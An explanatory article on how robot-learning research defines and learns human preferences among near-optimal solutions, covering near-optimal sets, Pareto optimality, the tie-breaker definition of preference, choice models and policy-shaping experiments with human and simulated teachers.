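# Human preferences among near-optimal solutions in robot learning

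## Tasks with more than one good solution

A robot can often do a task well in several ways. It can load a dishwasher from the back or the front, or cross a room on either side of a table. The people who teach the robot or live with it often prefer one way even when another works as well or nearly as well. These preferences are the subject of a small body of research in robot learning, the field in which machines learn behaviour from data, trial and error, and people. The research draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

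### States, actions, reward and policy

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, define it by five parts: the states the system can be in, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, the reward for each action, and a discount factor. For a robot that carries a cup, a state is the position of the robot and the cup at one moment, and an action is a small movement. The reward might be positive for delivering the cup and slightly negative for every second on the way. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of the future.

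A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state. When the robot follows it, the result is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A solution is a way of doing the task, and the word can mean either the policy or the trajectory it produces. The task return of a policy is the total reward it earns on average under the stated task:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

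Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a task with a fixed end, γ can be 1. J* is the highest task return that any policy reaches, and a policy that reaches it is optimal.

Suppose a robot in a flat has to bring a cup to a desk. Route A, past the window, has a task return of 10.0. Route B, past the sofa, has a return of 9.8, and route C, through the hall, has a return of 7.0. A table stands between A and B, so the robot cannot drive midway between them. Routes A, B and C lie at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the window. A person in the room can see these distances, but they are not part of the task return. The resident prefers route B.

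### Why the best solution is often not unique

Many tasks have more than one optimal policy because two actions in the same state can lead to equally good futures. The number of optimal policies grows very fast with the number of such states. Suppose a robot has to cross a floor of five by five tiles from one corner to the opposite one in as few steps as possible. It needs eight steps, four to the right and four up, in any order. On 16 of the tiles, both moves are equally good. A policy can choose either move on each of those tiles independently, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, optimal policies. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues built a simulated grid with 57 states that each have two equally good actions, and therefore 2⁵⁷ optimal policies.

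Counts like these overstate the variety that anyone would notice. The 65,536 policies on the tiled floor produce only 70 different paths from the starting corner, which is still a lot, because many of them differ only on tiles the robot never visits. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, observe that several optimal policies for one objective are typically different strategies, which visit different states or take different actions. They distinguish this from the effect they study, in which separately trained neural networks act identically and differ only in the inputs they rely on. A resident watching two such networks drive the robot could not tell them apart, and so would have no reason to prefer either.

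Small changes to the reward can also break exact ties. If routes A and B both earned exactly 10.0 but one took longer, raising the penalty per second by a thousandth would break the tie. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that, in processes where the agent can get from any state to any other, a small random change to the rewards removes ties between optimal actions with probability one. Designers rarely know the right reward to the third decimal place, so a theory of preferences that covered only exact ties would depend on arbitrary details of how they wrote the reward.

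### The near-optimal set

The usual way out is to ask for nearly the best task return instead of exactly the best. Slack, written ε, is the amount of task return that a solution may give up and still count as near-optimal. The near-optimal set contains every policy π that satisfies

J(π) ≥ J* − ε

With a slack of 0.5, the threshold in the cup example is 9.5. Only routes A and B pass it, so they form the near-optimal set. A slack of 0.1 would leave only A, and a slack of 3 would include all three routes. The resident's preference for B over A is a solution preference because both routes are in the near-optimal set. In *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning*, Tripathi, Cao and Hayes base their definition of preference on such situations.

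Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the same inequality in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where they treat a task as a set of acceptable policies. Every acceptable policy must come within ε of the best, and every other policy must do worse than all the acceptable ones. One of their examples shows that allowing this slack can separate some sets of policies that exact ties cannot. An agent chooses between action 1 and action 2 at each of two decisions, and every policy is acceptable except taking action 2 both times. The acceptable policies tie exactly only if action 2 loses no reward at either decision, but then taking it twice is also optimal. If action 2 instead lowers the return by 0.3 each time (ignoring discounting) and the slack is 0.5, taking it once stays within the slack, while taking it twice lowers the return by 0.6 and exceeds it.

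Near-optimality is a property of a whole solution. Small losses add up, so a person who chooses an almost-best action at every step can end up with a solution well outside the near-optimal set. Milani Fard and Pineau address this problem in systems that advise doctors. Their method offers a set of actions in each state and guarantees the result even for the worst combination the user could pick.

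The mathematics does not determine how large the slack should be. Milani Fard and Pineau give two reasons to tolerate a difference between actions. The difference may be too small to matter in practice, as when two treatments differ by less than doctors would consider medically significant. Or the estimates may come from too little data to tell which action is better. In the first case, the doctor can choose based on factors the system does not capture, such as a patient's wishes about side effects.

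Some methods define near-optimality by a ratio. DOMiNO, an algorithm from 2022, trains several policies at once. The first policy maximises reward alone, and the others have to differ from one another. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains that these others count as near-optimal when their average reward exceeds a fixed fraction α of the first policy's. With α at 0.9, the threshold for the cup is 9.0, and the near-optimal set is again A and B. The two definitions can give different sets when the designer shifts or rescales the reward. If every return rises by 100, the ratio also admits route C, because 107 is more than nine tenths of 110, while a slack of 0.5 gives the same set as before. If every return is ten times as large, the ratio gives the same set but a slack of 0.5 now excludes B, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the reward.

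Algorithms can easily find many near-optimal solutions to tasks more complex than toy grids. The experiments in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) produced ten policies for simulated walking bodies with α at 0.9, and lower values of α allowed more diversity. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the search to policies that take camera-like images as input, adapting PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a population of policies. On image-based tasks, the population matched the quality of ordinary PPO with substantially higher diversity. However, diversity does not indicate which policy a particular person would want.

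### Near-optimal is different from Pareto-optimal

The near-optimal set is different from the set of Pareto-optimal solutions in multi-objective optimisation. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that with a single objective, any two policies can be ranked by their return or are equal. With several objectives, this is not always possible, since one policy may be better on the first objective and worse on the second. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) gives the standard replacement, which is dominance. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution dominates it.

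Suppose that greater distance from the window is a second objective. For comparison only, the table also includes a version of route B in which the robot makes a pointless stop.

| Solution | Task return | Distance from window | Near-optimal (ε = 0.5) | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10.0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Route B | 9.8 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Route B with a stop | 9.6 | 1 | yes | no, route B dominates it |
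| Route C | 7.0 | 2 | no | yes |

A solution can be Pareto-optimal without being near-optimal, and vice versa. Route C is Pareto-optimal because no other route stays as far from the window, but it gives up far too much task return to be near-optimal. The version of route B with a stop is near-optimal but not Pareto-optimal, because route B without the stop dominates it. A designer can identify near-optimal solutions with one objective and a tolerance. Identifying Pareto-optimal solutions requires no tolerance, but somebody has to name every objective in advance, and a resident who likes route B may be unable to say why.

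### What a person can tell the robot

A person who gives a learning agent information of this sort is a teacher, and the information comes in four main forms.

- In a demonstration the teacher performs the task or guides the robot through it, for instance by leading it along route B.
- In a comparison the teacher looks at two solutions, say A and B, and picks the better one.
- In a correction the teacher changes what the robot is doing or proposes to do, for example by pushing it towards the sofa. The change need not be perfect: Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, asked users only for a trajectory slightly better than the robot's current one.
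- Evaluative feedback is a "good" or "bad" about the action the agent has just taken. In the algorithm that Sahni and colleagues tested, it applies only to the state in which the agent took that action.

A robot can also combine demonstrations with comparisons. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot arm learned more about the task from both than from the first demonstrations alone.

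Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour instead of having the designer write it. The algorithm looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations as attempts to do well. This requires a model of how people choose, and the model has to allow for mistakes, since a single clumsy demonstration would otherwise rule out the true reward.

The most common choice is the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that it can cover a wide range of feedback, provided that one treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options C. In a comparison C contains the two solutions on show. In a demonstration it contains every trajectory the teacher could have performed, and in a correction every push the teacher could have given. Even a "good" or "bad" fits the scheme, as a choice between what the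 robot did and what the teacher had expected of it. The probability that the person picks solution ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(β·r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·r(ξ′))

where r(ξ) is the value of the solution to that person, the sum runs over all options ξ′ in C, and β is a rationality parameter. As Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain, β = 0 describes somebody who chooses at random, and as β grows without limit all the probability moves to the best option. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from the idea of a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some ε of the best. The larger this ε, the smaller β. That is a looser relative of slack, because it limits the average loss and excludes no single option.

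Suppose that r in the formula is only the task return. With β = 1, the model predicts that a person offered all three routes will pick A with probability 53.5%, B with 43.8% and C with 2.7%. With β = 10, the probabilities are 88.1% for A, 11.9% for B and almost zero for C. No non-negative value of β makes B more likely than A, so under this model a resident who picks B nearly every time must be making repeated errors. This problem comes from the assumption that r is only the task return.

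The robot has the same difficulty when it acts. If it maximises task return, it takes route A, and if it accepts any route within the slack, it has no basis for choosing B over A. The designer therefore needs another way to represent the resident's reason for wanting B. The designer could write it into the reward function, use it to choose within the near-optimal set, or supply it as an input to the policy.

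## What counts as a preference among near-optimal solutions

A designer has to know what sort of reason the resident has for wanting route B before choosing how to represent it. The resident may like a clear view of the window, have a safety concern, be mistaken about where the furniture stands, or have no reason at all. Tripathi and colleagues observe that preference-learning research lacked a strict definition that separates a preference from the task specification, and they offer one.

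### Preference as a tie-breaker

Under Tripathi and colleagues' definition, a preference can exist only where several options have the same expected reward. At every other decision, the reward function alone determines the right choice, so a person's choice shows only whether they did the task correctly or made a mistake. They then widen the definition to include perceived ties, where the rewards differ but a person treats the options as equally good. Their example is a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000,001, where most people would choose based on something other than the amount.

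Applying the definition means comparing the true reward for the task with a second reward function, derived from the person's behaviour, that describes how she sees the task. There are three cases.

- The person's reward is identical to the true one. The robot can adapt to her behaviour without difficulty. A resident who leads the robot along route A fits this case.
- The person's reward is admissible. It differs from the true one, but her behaviour still meets the basic requirements for success, as route B does.
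- The person's reward is inadmissible. Her behaviour falls short of those requirements, and the robot should not adapt to it. Route C belongs here if a return of 7.0 is too low.

Tripathi's master's thesis, *Breaking the Tie* (2023), illustrates the idea with two coffee shops. They lie on equally long routes to work and sell the same things at the same prices, but shop A plays loud music in the morning. A customer who wants a calm start goes to shop B, and the preference breaks an exact tie. Now suppose the route past shop B is longer by δ. Tripathi concludes that if the customer still goes there, the customer perceives the two options as equivalent. If δ becomes very large, the choice is no longer reasonable, and the preference is incompatible with the task. Tripathi looks for the value of δ at which this happens, which corresponds to the slack ε.

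The conclusion about the moderate detour is doubtful. The customer may know that shop B takes four minutes longer and think a quiet coffee is worth it, in which case she is making a trade-off rather than perceiving a tie. If every such choice counts as proof of a perceived tie, then perception is irrelevant to the definition, and the threshold alone separates preferences from mistakes.

Perceived ties, unlike real ties, are also not transitive. Suppose the resident cannot notice a difference in task return below 0.3, and the flat offers a series of routes with returns of 10.0, 9.8, 9.6 and so on down to 7.0. Each route ties with the next, yet the first and last differ by 3, which the resident can notice. The near-optimal set avoids this problem because each route's loss is measured from the best return.

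The poster and the thesis also give the person's reward function different roles. In the poster, a choice that looks suboptimal under the true reward must be equivalent to an optimal one under the person's reward. Routes A and B would then both score 10.0 under the resident's reward, which would not capture her preference between them. In the thesis, the person's reward models the preference itself, so B would score higher than A. Tripathi therefore states that no preference exists when the two reward functions are the same. The thesis's version is easier to compute, but it makes the preference part of a reward function, so a critic can ask why it needs a separate name.

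### An acceptability test and its threshold

The thesis turns the definition into a procedure with five steps.

1. The robot learns an optimal policy from the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. A person demonstrates the task, and inverse reinforcement learning infers her reward. A neural network assigns a reward to each state according to its features. The algorithm works out how a robot with that reward would behave, compares how often the robot and the person visit each state, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.
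3. The robot derives a policy from the inferred reward.
4. It runs the optimal policy many times. Chance makes the returns vary, and the range that holds 95% of them sets the limits of what is acceptable.
5. It runs the person's policy many times and compares the returns with that range. A policy whose returns lie inside is acceptable, and one whose returns lie outside is not. If the two overlap in part, the robot learns only from the trajectories inside the range.

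Tripathi tried this on a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, hitting a bomb loses 3, and either one ends the game. A cell between two walls gives 1 extra point, each cell in the top row takes away 1, and every step has a penalty. One user reached the goal but skipped the extra point, and this policy passed the test. Another user hit the bomb, and that policy failed. The last user collected the extra point and sometimes reached the goal, but by a longer path that circled the bomb. Those returns partly overlapped the range, and the policy the robot learned from the acceptable trajectories avoided the bomb.

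In the other experiment, a car had to drive on a simulated three-lane motorway for 30 time steps without a collision. Tripathi produced the demonstrations by steering with a keyboard. The test rejected the policy of one driver, who sped, followed other cars too closely, overtook often and finally crashed. It accepted part of the policy of the other driver, who drove too fast at times and changed lanes but did not crash.

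Tripathi constructed all five users as examples. They show that the procedure can filter out failures, but not that it can recognise a preference. The user who skipped the extra point may have preferred a direct path or overlooked the point. The thesis rules out the second explanation by assuming that the person knows the environment completely and that any gap between the two rewards is due to preference.

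A deeper problem is that the threshold depends on how random the environment is. Suppose route A's returns follow a bell curve centered on 10.0, and we use the central 95% as the range. The table shows which routes have an average return within that range.

| Standard deviation of route A's returns | Lower end of the range | Routes inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | A |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | A |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | A and B |
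| 2 | 6.1 | A, B and C |

The threshold depends on how much the optimal policy's return varies by chance, even though the resident and her reasons are the same in every row. If nothing is random, every run of the optimal policy earns the same return, so only exact ties pass. In a flat where children keep running into the robot's way, even the long trip through the hall passes. The motorway experiment has the same weakness. Tripathi added random noise to the vehicles' speed and angular acceleration because the simulator's dynamics were deterministic, and a different amount of noise would have moved the threshold.

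Milani Fard and Pineau also did not give random outcomes as a reason for tolerating a loss. After enough runs, a designer can know the average returns of A and B precisely, even if single runs vary a great deal. Because the method assumes complete knowledge, the threshold cannot be defended on the grounds that people perceive more ties when varying outcomes make small differences hard to notice. Tripathi calls the bound "very strict" and suggests looser ones, including separate thresholds for individual features of the task.

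### Definitions based on how a task is done

More recent work usually defines preferences without mentioning ties. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, treats a preference as a constraint on how the robot reaches the task goal, independent of the goal itself. A robot told to put a mug on the table might also have to keep away from one area, turn the handle outwards or use a coaster. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also separates how a robot performs a task from what it accomplishes. In that paper, a label such as "grasp low" does not rank that style above "grasp high", since each is correct when somebody asks for it.

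This definition is easier to apply because it needs no estimate of the best possible return, but it is also much more permissive. Li and colleagues count a preference as satisfied only if the robot completes the task, but they set no limit on how much return the robot may lose by following the preference. Route C delivers the cup, so a preference for route C would qualify.

*Assistax* (2025), a simulator for robots that help people with washing, feeding and similar tasks, goes further. It supplements the task reward with a reward for matching the person's preferred force, speed and number of contacts, with a budget of 40 to 50% of the maximum reward per step. In the scratching task, this raises the theoretical maximum total from 1,000 to 2,000. A preference with that much weight can easily lead the robot to choose a solution that is worse at the task. If the cup robot earned 5 extra points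 for each unit of distance from the window, route C would total 17.0, against 14.8 for B and 10.0 for A.

The tie-breaker definition is therefore the most restrictive of these. Its advantage is that it sets a limit on how much satisfying a wish can reduce task performance before the wish no longer counts as a preference among good solutions.

### Other reasons for choosing route B

A demonstration of route B can have several causes besides a solution preference. In each of the following variants, the resident leads the robot past the sofa exactly as before, so the robot records the same trajectory.

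Suppose a baby sleeps in a cot by the window and the cup holds hot tea. The resident takes route B because nobody should carry hot tea over the cot, which is a task requirement that the designer forgot to state. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) separates preferences from requirements with a definition from automated planning. A preference is a condition that the user would like to see met but is prepared to see unmet because it would take too much time or other resources, or because it conflicts with other goals. If something blocked route B, a resident with a mere preference would accept route A, while the baby's parent would rather go without tea. The boundary is easy to miss in practice. One preference in the tests by Li and colleagues is to pick up a mug by its handle, but a prompt that conveys it mentions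 that the mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, and a person who says this is probably stating a requirement.

To an observer, a choice based on an error looks the same as a preference. A resident may avoid route A because she believes a chair is still in the way, although somebody moved it yesterday. Once she learns this, she switches to A. A solution preference remains after such a correction because it does not depend on a false belief about the task.

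A habit may involve no belief to correct. The desk used to stand beside the sofa, and the resident still walks that way without thinking, but she does not mind if the robot takes route A. Hong and colleagues note that demonstrations in large robot datasets often follow whatever pattern the operator found natural. A robot that copies such a pattern may be reproducing something that was convenient for the operator but that no user asked for.

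The resident may also be indifferent between the routes and have just happened to be standing near the sofa. Any small advantage would then decide her choice, so she would choose route A if it became two seconds faster.

Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a resident must choose between a route that disturbs a guest asleep on the sofa and one that disturbs her father, who is reading at the window, and she cannot say which would be worse. Making route A two seconds faster would not help her decide, but it would if she had considered the routes equally good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana and having no preference at all, as some people may have none between justice and mercy.

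A single reward function cannot represent this last case, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that reward functions can express only goals that involve no such incomparability. Recording the resident's answer as a tie would also teach the robot that disturbing the guest or the father hardly matters, when both matter a great deal. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* explains, for language models, that training on pairs marked as equal reduces the weight a model gives to the features that differ within each pair. Some statistical models of comparisons therefore allow separate answers for "equal" and "cannot compare".

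### The objection that everything is one reward

There is a more basic objection to the whole idea of a solution preference. It runs as follows.

1. Whatever a person wants from the robot, including how it does the task, amounts to a ranking of solutions.
2. If the ranking is coherent, a single reward function can represent it.
3. Under the reward function that represents the resident's ranking, route B scores higher than route A. If a trip past the sofa is worth an extra 0.5 to her, B earns 10.3 and A earns 10.0.
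4. A solution with the highest reward is optimal, and choosing it needs no further explanation.

Route B is therefore simply optimal. The original task return did not fully describe what the resident wanted, and "preference" is a name for the part the designer left out.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes the view of Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that one numerical reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Bowling and colleagues showed that a person's ranking of outcomes fits a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action exactly when it meets five conditions. She must be able to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them (completeness), and her ranking must contain no cycles (transitivity). Mixing both options with the same chance of a third must not change their order (independence). For any good, middling and bad outcome,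 some gamble between the good and the bad one must be exactly as attractive as the middling one (continuity). Finally, putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Some wishes fail these conditions. Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks that no reward of this kind can express. For example, the resident of the flat might want the robot to return from the desk by the route it took there. If the robot's state at the desk does not record the outward route, the reward for each return route is the same whichever way the robot came, so it cannot favour the matching route. A designer can fix this by adding the outward route to the state. A plain liking for route B meets all five conditions anyway, so the objection cannot be dismissed on mathematical grounds.

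However, the single-reward view explains less than it seems to. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any fixed policy is optimal for a reward that gives +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Such a reward exists for the resident who wrongly believes that a chair is in the way, and for the one who walks past the sofa out of habit. The fact that route B is optimal under some reward therefore does not show that anyone wants it.

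Defenders of a separate notion can also reply that the task and the preference may come from different people. A manufacturer or an employer may define the task, while each user brings her own preferences. Narcomey and colleagues rely on this difference when they treat the task as known and fixed, and preferences as varying between users and over time. The difference disappears when the resident lives alone and sets the task herself. Keeping the two apart also has a practical benefit. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) retrained a reward model for closing a drawer on 200 artificial comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. The retrained model gave high reward only in a narrow set of situations, and a robot following it might push the table instead of the drawer. Freezing the original model and training a small addition to it worked better. This supports storing the preference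 separately, but the robot still maximises a single reward that combines the task and the preference.

The task may also take priority over the preference. When the two conflict, Li and colleagues score the robot on whether it completes the original task. Their trained model did not reliably put the task first. It completed the task against the preference in 33.3% of trials, followed the preference at the expense of the task in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%.

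A single reward cannot fully capture strict priority of this kind. Suppose A and B both earn exactly 10.0, and the resident prefers B but never gives up any task return to satisfy a preference. She ranks B above A and A above C. Continuity requires a gamble between B and C that is exactly as good as A. No such gamble exists, because any chance of C brings the expected task return below 10.0, which makes the gamble worse than A, and with no chance of C the gamble is simply B, which is better than A.

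But the argument applies only to exact ties and a person who never trades task return for a preferred route. The resident who gives up 0.2 of task return for route B does trade, and a modest bonus for B describes her preference well. Even with an exact tie, a bonus of 0.001 for B leads to the same choice if the robot has only a short list of routes.

A single preference may also apply to many tasks. Hong and colleagues trained a robot arm to pass close to an obstacle or far from it while moving objects, and then had it push a bowl past the obstacle. They also transferred a choice between direct and bank shots from air hockey to billiards. Their method labels demonstrations of the new task with the preferences it has already learned to recognise. The robot followed the requested preference in 92.5% of trials, compared with 52.5% after ordinary retraining without labels. However, the new demonstrations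 had to contain both styles, and the evaluation had only ten trials per command.

Li and colleagues found much weaker transfer. Preference satisfaction fell from 82.5% to 28.4% when they changed the layout of the scene but kept the task and the preference, and performance remained limited when the task changed too. We also can't neatly separate preferences from requirements by how widely they apply. "Do not spill" applies to almost every task with a cup, while the resident may care about route B only when she is working at her desk.

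The reply is weakest on what counts as part of the task. If the designer had included a small penalty for blocking the window in the task reward, route B would have been optimal, and the resident's solution preference would have disappeared without any change in what she wants. The tie-breaker definition takes the task reward as given, so whether her wish counts as a preference depends partly on what the designer chose to include in that reward.

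## Evidence from people who teach learning agents

A resident who says "bad" when the robot sets off along route A may think the route is worse for the task, or she may just prefer route B. The robot receives the same word either way. Most experiments on this question use small computer games. In the simplest games, researchers can work out every optimal policy, so they can tell when a teacher has rejected an action that was as good as the one she wanted.

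### Policy shaping

Treating evaluative feedback as reward to be maximised, say +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", often creates cycles of reward that lead to unintended behaviour, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. If the resident praises every step towards the sofa and ignores steps back, the robot can collect more reward by pacing to and fro than by delivering the cup. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the recognition that human feedback is not a task reward as the central theoretical contribution of this line of research.

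Policy shaping instead treats feedback as evidence about whether an action is optimal. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm for this called Advise. It assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that each remark agrees with it with probability C, the consistency of the feedback. A flawless teacher has a C of 1, and remarks with a C of 0.5 carry no information. Let Δ be the number of times the teacher has called an action "good" in a given state, minus the number of times she has called it "bad". Starting from even odds, the probability that the action is optimal is

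P_c(a) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The agent also learns from the task reward, which gives it another probability for each action, P_q(a). It multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

P(a) = P_q(a)·P_c(a) / Σ P_q(a′)·P_c(a′)

Suppose the cup robot has learned that routes A, B and C have returns of 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) set the parameter C to 0.7 and made P_q proportional to exp(value/1.5), which is the Boltzmann formula applied to the agent's own choices. The robot therefore starts out choosing route A with probability 49.7%. If the resident then says "bad" about route A once, its Δ becomes −1 and its P_c becomes 0.3, while P_c for the other routes stays at 0.5. Multiplying P_q by P_c gives 0.149 for route A, 0.218 for route B and 0.034 for route C, and dividing each product by their sum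 gives the middle column of the table.

| Route | Before feedback | After one "bad" about A | After one "good" about B instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.7% | 37.3% | 42.4% |
| B | 43.5% | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| C | 6.7% | 8.4% | 5.7% |

Either remark makes B the most likely route. But calling A "bad" also makes the long trip through the hall more likely, even though the resident has not mentioned the hall.

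Griffith and colleagues acknowledged that several actions can be optimal in the same state, but their experiments assumed that the teacher knows only one, so each "good" for one action also counted as evidence against the others. In a state with only two actions, one "good" for each would cancel out. The researchers removed ties from their games by subtracting 10 points from the reward for each extra optimal action. With perfect feedback after every action, their algorithm, Advise, learned faster than three methods that convert feedback into a number. However, the teacher was a program, and the researchers had removed the exact ties in which a preference between equally good actions could appear.

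### People and a simulated teacher in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers. In their version of Pac-Man, eating all the food earns 500 points, a collision with the ghost loses 500, each pellet earns 10 and each time step costs 1. The participants watched five-minute videos of games on two boards and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". A simulated teacher rated the same recorded actions. It labeled an action correct if one particular policy that always won would have chosen it, and bad otherwise. It gave no rating for actions it had not encountered while learning to win. The researchers then gave each set of ratings to a learning agent and averaged the agent's score over 1,000 games.

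| Source of feedback | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The simulated teacher improved the score by 18 points on both boards, while people improved it by 36 on one and 59 on the other. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow partly because they treat every learning run as a separate sample, even though each person's ratings were used in 30 runs. If the whole spread came from differences between people, the intervals would widen to about ±6 and ±22 points, but people would still be ahead. A greater weakness is that there was only one simulated teacher, and one based on a different winning policy might have taught better.

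Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people did better because they did not discourage other ways of winning. They found that the simulated teacher had marked actions from a different winning strategy as bad. This fits the explanation but does not test it, since the two sets of ratings also differed in other ways. For example, people gave no rating about 30% of the time, and for different reasons from the simulated teacher. A cleaner test would compare two simulated teachers that differ only in how many winning policies they accept.

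The participants' silence was also hard to interpret. After the main ratings, the researchers told half of the participants that Pac-Man would take silence as approval. Their new ratings were less useful, with scores of 447 and 371, about the same as the simulated teacher's. The other half were told that silence would count as criticism, and their ratings did nearly as well as before, at 459 and 410. Yet agents learned better when the algorithm counted silence as "good", even with ratings from people who had been told the opposite. This may be partly because the recorded play was better than random, so approving of all of it already helped. A resident who likes route B but has nothing against A might well stay silent about A, and it is not clear from these results what a robot should conclude from that.

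### Two optimal paths, one of them risky

Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies*, asked directly whether people favour one optimal policy over another when they give feedback. In a gridworld where exploration carried significant risk, 60% of participants preferred to discourage the agent from exploring the risky part, and 40% said they had no preference. These percentages are weak evidence because the abstract of this two-page paper gives neither the number of participants nor the wording of the question.

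It is also unclear whether the 60% had a solution preference at all. The companion paper by Sahni and colleagues describes a gridworld of this kind, in which two paths of equal length lead to a goal worth 10 points and one of them runs beside pits that subtract 10 points. Every move works as intended, so a trained agent never falls in, and both paths are optimal. The pits are dangerous only during learning, when the agent sometimes moves at random to explore.

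Suppose the agent makes a tenth of its moves at random, the risky path takes eight steps, and at each step one of the four directions leads into a pit. Ignoring steps lost to other random moves, the agent falls in on about 18% of its trips, and its average reward drops from 10 to 6.3. With a slack of 0.5, the risky path is near-optimal after training but far from it during training. A participant could therefore discourage the risky path to prevent falls during training, yet not care which path the agent takes after training.

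The percentages fit this reading because they add up to 100, which means that nobody preferred the risky path. If the participants had been expressing taste, as the resident does when she favours the sofa side, at least a few would probably have preferred the risky path, although a small sample could miss them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling participants that the agent has finished learning and no longer moves at random, and then asking again. If participants still favoured the safer path, that would point to a solution preference rather than a wish for safe learning.

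The study also included another gridworld, but the abstract gives no percentages for it. If people favoured one of two equally safe paths, that would be better evidence of a solution preference than any result from the risky gridworld, because safety could not explain the choice.

### How the teacher's strategy changes learning speed

The companion paper replaces people with four kinds of simulated teacher. All of them know at least part of an optimal policy, but they respond differently when several actions are equally good.

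- The all-policy teacher approves of every optimal action and rejects every other one.
- The single-policy teacher knows one optimal policy and rejects everything else, including actions that are just as good.
- The single-path teacher knows one route to the goal and comments only when the agent is on it.
- The adaptive teacher starts by approving of every optimal action and then increasingly backs the one the agent has chosen most often. If the agent has tried one optimal action five times and another three times, the teacher approves of the less frequent one with probability e⁻², or 13.5%.

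For the gridworlds with pits, Sahni and colleagues also built versions of the single-policy and single-path teachers that favour either the safe or the risky path. Every teacher commented with probability 0.3 when it had feedback to give. The agent gave more weight to "good" than to "bad". Starting from even odds, one "good" raised the agent's estimate of the probability that an action was optimal to 78%, and one "bad" lowered it to 33%.

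In the small gridworld with pits, across 1,000 runs, the agent reached near-optimal reward from about episode 109 with the risky-policy teacher and from about episode 177 with the all-policy teacher. Until those episodes, a statistical test could still distinguish the average reward from the optimum, so the episode numbers depend partly on the number of runs. Surprisingly, the teacher who steered the agent along the risky path past the pits taught it faster than the one who accepted both paths, because the agent had less to explore. The teachers who favoured the safe path were faster still. The order of the teachers changed in other gridworlds.

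| Gridworld | Fastest learning | Slower learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with pits | safe-path and safe-policy teachers | all-policy teacher, behind even the risky-policy one |
| Large, with pits | safe-policy teacher | all-policy and adaptive teachers, behind the safe-path one |
| Large, without pits | all-policy teacher, by a small margin | single-path teacher |
| Large, with pits and random starting positions | all-policy and adaptive teachers | safe-policy and risky-policy teachers |

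The large gridworlds have 2⁵⁷ optimal policies, so an agent that is still exploring seldom stays on the one path that the single-path teacher knows, and it hears little from that teacher. Without pits, a wrong move only wastes time, and the teacher who gives the most information has a slight advantage. Random starting positions reverse the order because the agent has to learn what to do everywhere. The risky-policy teacher even overtakes the safe-policy one around episode 15, since an agent with experience near the pits can cope when it starts beside them. Sahni and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the agent's moves with random ones in the large gridworld without pits. This left the order much the same, so randomness alone does not explain the reversal, and it made the single-path teacher even slower.

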